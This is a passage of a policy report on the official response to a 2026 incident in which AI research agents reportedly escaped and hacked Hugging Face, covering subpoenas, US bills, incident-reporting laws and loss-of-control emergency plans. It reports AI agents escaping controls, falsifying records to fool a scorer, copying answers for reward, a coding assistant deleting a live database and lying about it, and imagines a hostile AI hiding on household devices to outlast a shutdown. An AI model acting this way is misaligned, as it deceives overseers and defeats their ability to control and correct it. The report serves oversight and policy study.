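Officials moved nearly as fast. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI questions about the breach. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company, citing the Hugging Face hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees from retaliation, and suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

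Unlike a letter of this kind, a subpoena can compel a company to answer. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced one on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's admission. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) again cites the hack.

The European Commission took longer to act. On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

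Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased research model, which strengthens the company's case for exemption, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already public. If the exemption applies, the Act covers a model in a customer's hands better than the same model in the laboratory, where this failure took place.

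The subpoena and the Commission's requests both rest on powers that legislators had granted before July, which is probably why officials could issue them within weeks or months of the breach.

### Congress already had a bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. As Kingdon would have expected, they had a ready-made proposal to draw on. Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), traces the bill to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that Trahan supported that draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

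After the incidents, politicians were willing to accept more regulation of AI. The federal government had actively opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 4 December there were three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift.

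All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
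- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE draft's liability rule fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, and its provision for testing before internal use would cover the gap that lawyers see in the European law. These matches hint that the incidents shaped the draft, but Hashim and colleagues do not attribute the three bills to the incidents, and a drafter who had worried about AI agents for years might have written the same clauses.

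The bills are also far from taking effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three other proposals in mid-September, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and reported senators saying that none was moving. None of the bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September. The SAFE draft's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its measures would start after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on 4 December, those measures would have begun in June 2028.

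In the meantime, the White House has relied on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines, the first requiring the companies to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord gives nobody the power to fine a company that misses a deadline, though missing one might displease the president.

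| Date in 2026 | Measure | Do those responsible cite the incidents? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Yes | Voluntary |
| 3 August | Fifteen states demand records from OpenAI | Yes | Request, with a threat of legal action |
| 24 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Yes | Binding |
| Early September | Anthropic reveals a pause of several weeks | Yes | Voluntary |
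| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It cites alignment tests | Voluntary |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Unclear | Voluntary |
| 14 October (reported) | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Binding, if the AI Act applies |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay | No; Amodei denies a link | Voluntary |
| By 4 December | Three bills in Congress | Hard to separate; work on one began earlier | Proposed |
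| December or later | Formal European investigations | Yes | Planned |

The warning shot has not yet brought the hoped-for regulation in Washington. Kingdon's account fits what happened better, since the event mainly advanced people and proposals already in place.

### Has the attention lasted?

The strongest bills appeared 136 days after OpenAI's admission, although Downs's cycle would predict less interest by December. This is too short a time to refute the theory, and Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, each of which gave newspapers and legislators a new reason to return to the subject. The organised groups Birkland describes were ready too. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory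 independent audits. Their letter cites the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" alongside accounts from whistleblowers.

Other events could explain some of the activity. AI models kept improving, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for *Transformer*, the publication they write for, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. One poll cannot show whether concern rose in July or how long it lasted. To find out, pollsters would have to ask voters the same question before the breach, just after it and again the following year.

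Attention can also end because people think they have dealt with a problem. In October, Hashim (2026) argued this in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would use up the current chance to pass stronger rules. If so, the political pressure from the July breach could produce only a law that would not have prevented the breach.

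### What the measures leave out

Most of these measures address escape and hacking. Monitors that pause a run, blocked internet connections, subpoenas about a break-in and liability for harm to third parties all respond to what the agents at OpenAI did.

Concealed misbehaviour gets some attention. Amodei has described placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic with the access of an employee, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in law. His reason, given in the September essay that Ball discusses, is that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators can find what a company leaves out, but it is harder for them to find what a model hides, because the model might behave well for them too.

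Companies and governments have done almost nothing about the diffuse loss of influence. The closest thing to a remedy is a clause in the SAFE draft that would let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could stop companies from handing their research over to AI entirely. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities has a similar aim. Both measures concern AI companies, so they would not help a welfare agency find out how many of its decisions no human had examined, or require anyone to act on the number.

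This follows from how the measures came about. An attorney general needs a victim and a law that somebody may have broken, and a journalist needs something that happened this week. The Hugging Face incident met those needs, but citizens' gradual loss of their say does not, so even a very successful focusing event may draw attention away from that loss.

### A useful scare?

Small visible failures are arguably the best preparation available, because an organisation rarely learns so much about its weaknesses with so little harm. The breach killed nobody and left Hugging Face's public models intact. Yet it led Anthropic to search its old test records and two rivals to interrupt training, and it gave regulators a concrete case on which to try out their powers.

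But the information has to be used well, and the companies' fixes are narrower than the problem. Axios reports that OpenAI's training may have reinforced the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding. A monitor that blocks an agent's way out does not change what the agent learns from such a reward. Adler complained that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

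The fixes could also make people overconfident. Monitors based on what happened in July should catch other agents that write down their plans as openly as those agents did. A year without alarms might then mean that agents had stopped trying to escape, or that those still trying had learned to write down less of their plans.

Some proposals seem to be based on the wrong lesson. Senator Kennedy's proposed kill switch may be worth having for other emergencies, but OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents and was slow to decide to use them.

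Critics disagree about whether a general slowdown would be an overreaction. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so the companies' pauses are far too short. By contrast, the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that signatories of the staff letter were accused of naivety about China and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. It also notes that the companies could in theory have stopped their own work without asking Washington.

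In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object to making slower AI progress the main defence. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society must also be able to withstand the harm some of them will do. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" among the defences against AI risks and want it to become central, along with serious reform of institutions. They were announcing a new research organisation on such questions, so they had an interest in calling the subject neglected.

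The record since July supports them anyway. Nearly all the measures in the table aim to make developers more careful, which prevents failures or speeds their detection. Few would help a victim contain an attack or recover from one, although an offline copy in Ghana helped Maersk more than any investigation of the attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure particular harms and study the disruption of work, which could supply some of the counts that are missing for diffuse failures.

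They expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, to set the pace of AI's effects. That would lengthen the response window, but competition pushes organisations to delegate faster, and a longer window doesn't help if nobody notices that it has opened. Lifland's worry about the most advanced models also remains, since a society well prepared for ordinary attacks could still be unable to withstand a far more capable system that hides its aims.

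Resilience would have been of more practical help with failures on the scale of July's. Hugging Face had trouble finding a model that would analyze its attack logs, and nothing in the table would prevent the next victim from having the same problem.

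## Reporting laws and emergency plans: which failures would trigger them

California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law before the breach, then asked for a tougher one afterward (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But a lawsuit comes long after an emergency, while a reporting law is meant to give officials a chance to act during one.

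### What developers must report

The law, known as SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

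- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or gets hurt as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- There is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

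A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

That threshold is so high that an AI attack as damaging to England's health service as WannaCry would not meet it, and the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody. The deception clause comes closest to covering what the agents did, because they falsified records. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

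According to SF Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, the July 2025 draft of California's law would have required companies to report theft of, or tampering with, core code if it could lead to safety risks. A late change limited the duty to cases where somebody had already been harmed.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definitions almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) also lets the responsible office add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could widen the duty without passing another law.

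The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers more kinds of failure. A company must report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a cybersecurity breach if European law covers laboratory tests, which lawyers dispute.

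| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Companies that signed, for models posing systemic risk |
| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
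| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine for not reporting** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself; the AI Act has its own fines |

In both states the fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In Europe, companies may show that they comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code of Practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

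The European code requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, but they must report it only once it causes one of the listed kinds of harm. The code also defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Companies need to mention near misses only if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident that did happen. On lesser events, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act (2025) state: "The AI Act does not include reporting obligations for 'incidents'."

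### When the clock starts

All these deadlines run from the day a developer learns or suspects that something has happened. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the breach had counted under all three sets of rules, and all three had been in force, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in Brussels and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before any of those dates. The deadlines would not have brought the disclosure forward, because the delay came in the 55 days before OpenAI understood what it was seeing.

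Reporting duties can therefore speed up a government's decision, but only after the developer has detected the problem and worked out that its model was involved. They might even give companies a reason not to look very hard. New York's wording guards against a developer putting off a formal conclusion to delay its report, since the 72 hours start once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief. The wording does not help if the developer never reads the logs that would give it that knowledge.

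Both state laws keep the reports confidential. Officials may share them with other parts of government, and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality is reasonable because a description of how agents escaped could help the next attacker. But OpenAI's public admission led Anthropic to search its own records and find three break-ins. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to an emergency office in Sacramento, Anthropic might never have looked.

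The most promising provision for quiet failures, though it gets less attention, requires large developers to send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could then learn about a worrying pattern before anyone came to harm. However, the provision covers only assessments that developers have made, so a company that assesses little has little to summarise. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. SB 53 allows fines for large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks, so the omission may have been illegal.

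### What officials would do with a report

After a company files a report, California law requires only that the Office of Emergency Services review it. The law doesn't say which reports should trigger an emergency response or who should lead one.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) pointed to this gap in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report published two months before California passed its law. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, the same point on which European officials got stuck in their simulated crisis. One cause is that experts disagree about which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs are. Detection also depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently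 in real use than in tests.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. California and New York have now adopted it, but the thresholds are still missing.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, written by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, offers a scale that a government could use as a basis for reporting laws and emergency plans. It grades events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). The mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that do too little economic damage to count as national-level events in an official American risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is above that threshold. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction,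 a much higher bar than in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The scale is good for sorting events afterwards. In the first hours of an incident, though, nobody knows how severe or persistent it will be, and it may move from one grade to the next while officials discuss it.

The playbook's more original idea is a "state of vulnerability" that comes before any incident, in which AI has enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state, because they expect competition and rising capabilities to lead people to give AI systems more and more access to important systems. Society would then have to stop any trigger from taking effect for as long as the state lasts.

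Their main practical advice is to limit where an AI system works, what it can access and what it may do without permission. A system that drafts a ministry's letters, for instance, doesn't need to be able to send payments. These limits don't require anyone to detect bad intentions, so they are useful against both concealed and accidental failures.

### Ladders and circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher has the most detailed plan for what to do once control is lost. It treats "adversarial" loss of control differently from "accidental" loss of control. In the adversarial kind, an AI system is deliberately undermining people's control, so it will adapt to whatever they try. The accidental kind comes from how systems are connected or from people's dependence on them, without any AI system intending it.

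Gruetzemacher proposes responding to an adversary with a ladder of increasingly drastic steps, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Responders would take each step deliberately and keep it in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. For accidents, the plan relies on circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them.

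| Class | Against a hostile AI system | Against an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| **0: no serious restriction of infrastructure** | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a human must approve |
| **1: serious restrictions** | Cutting networks, denying it computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
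| **2: widespread emergency shutdown** | Turning off power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident closely resembles the Hugging Face breach, though it was published two months earlier. In the example, an agent in a data centre spreads malicious software through unknown flaws. Its operators notice and stop it, and they run later tests in a more secure environment.

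At the other extreme, Class 2 measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher requires extremely confident verification before anyone orders them, but concedes in a footnote that quick verification may be impossible. Governments took months to attribute the WannaCry cyberattack, which supports the footnote, and a hostile AI system might leave them less than five days.

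To choose the correct column, responders must also know whether they face an adversary, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work. OpenAI's failed repair in early July shows what can go wrong when people restart a service as they would reset a circuit breaker. A hostile system could be much worse. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on household devices, with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the system once officials have relaxed their restrictions.

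### Three failures, tested against every law and plan

Three invented cases show which failures would trigger these laws and plans. In the first, AI agents take control of the software that balances a power grid, and people die in the blackouts. In the second, a model used inside the company that developed it deletes records of failed safety checks and falsely reports to staff that it passed, but nobody is harmed. In the third, a ministry hands more decisions to an AI system every year until its officials, like those at the welfare agency described earlier, can no longer decide cases without it.

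| | Agents attack a power grid | A model deceives its developer's staff | A ministry can't decide without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Report within 24 hours or 15 days | Report within 15 days, if the company finds it and sees a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Nothing to report |
| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Report within 24 or 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | Nothing to report |
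| **EU code** | Report within 2, 5 or 10 days | Report only if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach or does other listed harm | At most, separate violations of rights, within 15 days |
| **Somani and colleagues** | Emergency response, but no agreed threshold | Better tests, and protection for whistleblowers | No trigger |
| **Stix and colleagues** | Bounded loss of control | Deviation, unless it does great damage | Outside their scale, but resembles the state of vulnerability |
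| **Gruetzemacher** | Escalation, Class 1 or 2 | Escalation, Class 0 | "Slow capture", to be met with circuit breakers |

The attack on the grid is a noisy failure, so it triggers all the reporting laws and emergency plans. But the duty to report falls on the model's developer, which may not know that its model is involved. Hugging Face studied the attack on its own servers and still could not tell whose agents were responsible. A power company in the same position could report to California, which accepts reports from the public, but it would not have to. So possibly no one would be required to give officials information in the days when they most needed it.

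The European deadline for reporting the attack depends on how lawyers read "irreversible". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the draft guidelines on the AI Act interpret a "serious" disruption broadly, but link "irreversible" to how reliably service can be restored. If power returned after two days, the developer might have five days to report a cyberattack, or ten to report a death, instead of two.

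The American laws count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, the only kind that requires no actual harm. This is the behaviour that worries alignment researchers most, and the otherwise broader European code has no equivalent. But the clause does not cover deception of anyone else, so nobody would have to report a model that misled a bank renting it. The developer also decides whether its own model's deception points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Employees can report such a danger to the attorney general, but SB 53's new protections cover only those whose job is to manage these risks.

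No reporting law covers the ministry's dependence on the model, because all three require an incident and there hasn't been one. The model follows its instructions, the ministry isn't its developer, and no particular day was worse than the one before. If a citizen in Europe wrongly lost a benefit, that might be a reportable violation of rights, but a report on that case would not show how few officials could still decide it properly.

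The European code asks developers to consider threats to democratic processes and concentration of power when they list a model's possible risks. A conscientious developer might therefore warn that ministries could come to depend on its product, but nobody would have to check later whether they had.

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but the state of vulnerability describes the ministry quite well. Its AI system has enough access to do great damage, and an ordinary software fault could stop benefit payments across the country. The playbook's limits on access and permissions would have helped in the first year, but by the eighth the ministry could not restrict the system without stopping its own work.

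### What would the ministry switch off?

Gruetzemacher is unusual in including gradual disempowerment in an emergency plan. The plan defines "slow capture" as a gradual loss of meaningful control over years, as people come to depend on AI and lose their skills and oversight. It classes slow capture as accidental, which puts it in the column for circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers work because in many accidents the parts keep driving each other. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. Each halt stopped falling prices from driving more selling, and traders came back to a market that still had everything they needed for normal trading.

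The ministry has no such spiral to interrupt. Officials have left and the remaining ones are out of practice, and switching off the software fixes neither problem. The ministry also has no equivalent of the 7% fall, because its measurable results, such as the speed of decisions and the cost per case, have kept improving.

Suppose somebody shut the system down anyway. In this invented example, the ministry has to decide 200,000 cases a month, and a trained official can decide 100. Without AI it would need 2,000 officials, but it has 150. In the first month they would decide 15,000 cases, leaving 185,000 people without an answer. If training replacements took 18 months, more than 3.3 million cases would be waiting by the time they started. No minister would wait that long, so the system would probably be running again within weeks.

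Gruetzemacher's rule for setting thresholds, under which officials should take a containment measure only when the failure does roughly as much damage as the measure would, makes this worse. The rule is sensible for an attack on a power grid, where the damage rises quickly and soon justifies a disruptive response. In the ministry, a shutdown would do more damage each year, so the threshold keeps rising while the visible damage from carrying on stays close to zero. A shutdown would do little damage in the first year, when nothing seems to call for it, but would be ruinous by the eighth.

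The plan does contain some tools that suit slow capture, though they aren't really circuit breakers. Its Class 0 measures for accidents include points at which a human must approve, and limits on how fast an AI system can make decisions alone. If the ministry had always required officials to decide one case in ten unaided, it would still employ 200 people who did so every day and could train others. Such a rule has to start before anything goes wrong, and it costs money every month.

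### Making a shutdown affordable

To reduce the harm from shutdowns, Gruetzemacher proposes that governments build resilience by investing beforehand in food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that a society can survive without the infrastructure it may have to turn off. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people will still have food. Gruetzemacher also thinks such investment could deter a hostile AI system, because the threat of a shutdown would be more credible. Resilience also includes protecting the ability to carry out a shutdown, for example with physical off switches for power plants that no cyberattack can bypass.

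In a footnote, Gruetzemacher restricts one of these benefits to hostile systems, reasoning that circuit breakers trip automatically, so nobody has to find the courage to authorise them. This is true of a stock exchange, but not of slow capture. Nothing would trip automatically in the ministry, so a cabinet would have to decide on a shutdown, and it would be far more willing to order one if payments would slow for a few months rather than stop. The argument for resilience is therefore stronger than Gruetzemacher claims.

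Keeping officials in practice also costs more than stockpiling. A government can buy grain once and store it for years, whereas officials who don't decide cases forget how, and eventually retire. To keep 200 of them in practice, the ministry would have to give them work that software does faster and more cheaply. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, which is plausible for grain and generators but less so for the 200 officials, who would be an obvious target for a finance minister looking for savings.

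Rehearsals could make the expense easier to defend. If the ministry handled one type of claim without AI for a month each year, it would learn how many more officials it needed, a figure Maersk lacked for its own staff before the NotPetya attack. A parliamentary committee could then ask about the shortfall.

### Thresholds that are too high or too low

A report costs much less than a shutdown, so a much lower chance of a real failure should be enough to trigger it. Suppose a real failure would do $100 million of damage that an early response could prevent. If a report takes $20,000 of staff time, it is worth writing whenever the chance of a real failure is above one in 5,000. If closing a data centre for a day costs $10 million, closing it is worthwhile only when that chance is above one in ten. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require a report only after someone has died or $1 billion of property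 has been lost, by which time officials would already know from the news.

A threshold this high also excludes evidence that appears before anyone is hurt. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June had hurt nobody, so no law would have made the company report it to an outsider, who might have asked why the test was still running.

Thresholds can also be too low. Stix and colleagues worry that calling every odd event a loss of control would teach people to ignore warnings and make the real danger look speculative. An office that received 5,000 reports for each real failure would soon stop reading them carefully. False alarms do the most harm when the response is automatic. After a breaker has cut off a working data centre a few times, somebody will disable it. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns.

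Aviation avoids some of this trade-off by treating near misses separately from accidents. Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States send confidential reports of close calls to a system run by NASA, which looks for patterns. A single report doesn't ground an airline. AI developers could likewise send monthly counts of escapes, deleted logs and ignored alerts, and file a full report only when a count rose sharply. The European code already defines a near miss, and from January New York's new office will have the power to ask for more information.

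This would have picked up OpenAI's agents in June, but it would still miss the ministry because nobody is required to count how many of the ministry's decisions an official could make alone.

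## Watching for quiet failures: indicators, public traces and registers of chronic risk

Reporting laws work only after somebody has noticed a failure. Intelligence services have the same difficulty with surprise attacks. During the Cold War, American analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as deploying forces or building up equipment, and watched for those signs, a method they called "indications and warning". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts this method to AI.

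### Seven signs and six levels

An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it happened, and an indication is evidence that it has. Tanks massing at a border would be an indicator of invasion, and a satellite photograph of them would be an indication. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend while appearing to comply.
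- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or working on human operators to get around their control.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or human help beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** learning a goal that gives the right results in training and the wrong ones elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect coins in a video game where they always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coins, it ran past them to the end.
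- **Drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over months of use.

They found some evidence of all seven, much of it from experiments. In one case from ordinary use in 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could undo the deletion.

The indications feed into a warning scale, which resembles the threat levels that governments publish for terrorism.

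| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| **0** | No indications anywhere |
| **1** | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| **3** | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| **4** | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, concealment, measurable harm |
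| **5** | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and intervene. At Level 3 people can still correct course, but at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability. However, none of the levels comes with a required action or anyone assigned to take it. In the military version, analysts' warnings could trigger responses that officials had written beforehand, whereas a minister who learned that AI had reached Level 3 would still have to work out what to do.

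The scale is also hard to apply. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2, even though it found three indicators in the British case, in which an agent invented people to press for the approval of malicious code. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three in one case are among the conditions for Level 4. By the Level 3 threshold, the database deletion would have reached that level in 2025, before the scale existed, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw deception, self-preservation and scheming in it.

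The think tank chose Level 2 because the incidents had moved from tests into real systems and shared one indicator. That rating may well be sensible, since a volunteer stopped the attempt before it did any harm, but it doesn't follow from the scale's written conditions. A cabinet using this scale in a crisis could lose hours arguing over the level, much as European officials argued in their simulated crisis over when routine cyberattacks became an emergency.

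According to the same article, all the summer's incidents shared three conditions: testers had turned off some safety filters, nobody was watching in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These may be more useful indicators, because anyone can check for them before an agent acts, without judging its intentions. A laboratory could prohibit running an agent under all three conditions unless a named person has signed for it.

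### What outsiders can see

Most signs of loss of control come from the companies that build AI, which choose what to publish. Bollinger and colleagues asked how much outsiders could learn from public evidence. They interviewed 14 experts from fields that rarely work together, including cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation, human rights investigations and AI safety.

The study uses two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself, which would take abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed goes beyond its intended role. From these models, the study derives 12 kinds of observable trace and rates each for how feasible it is to watch and how much it would reveal. Five concern how AI systems behave, five concern the computers, software and networks they use, and only two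 concern institutions.

Two traces rated high on both counts: conversations that users publish because an AI system disobeyed or manipulated them, and work out of proportion to the task, such as an agent doing far more than anyone asked or using a sophisticated method for a trivial purpose. The interviewees had most confidence in watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, but outsiders can see only part of it. Public purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings are easy to obtain but reveal less.

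Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these methods on a real loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one. They also acknowledge that investigators cannot use public evidence to detect one in real time or with much confidence, since the best evidence, such as a developer's own logs, is private. They recommend an international monitoring network that is independent of AI developers and takes no money from the industry. Without access to private logs, such a network would be better at identifying where to investigate than at establishing what happened.

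### 698 incidents in 3.4 million posts

The Loss of Control Observatory already collects users' published conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built it with money from the UK AI Security Institute. Bollinger and colleagues rank this kind of monitoring among their top priorities. Their endorsement isn't fully independent, because Tommy Shaffer Shane, who leads the Observatory's research, was their expert adviser.

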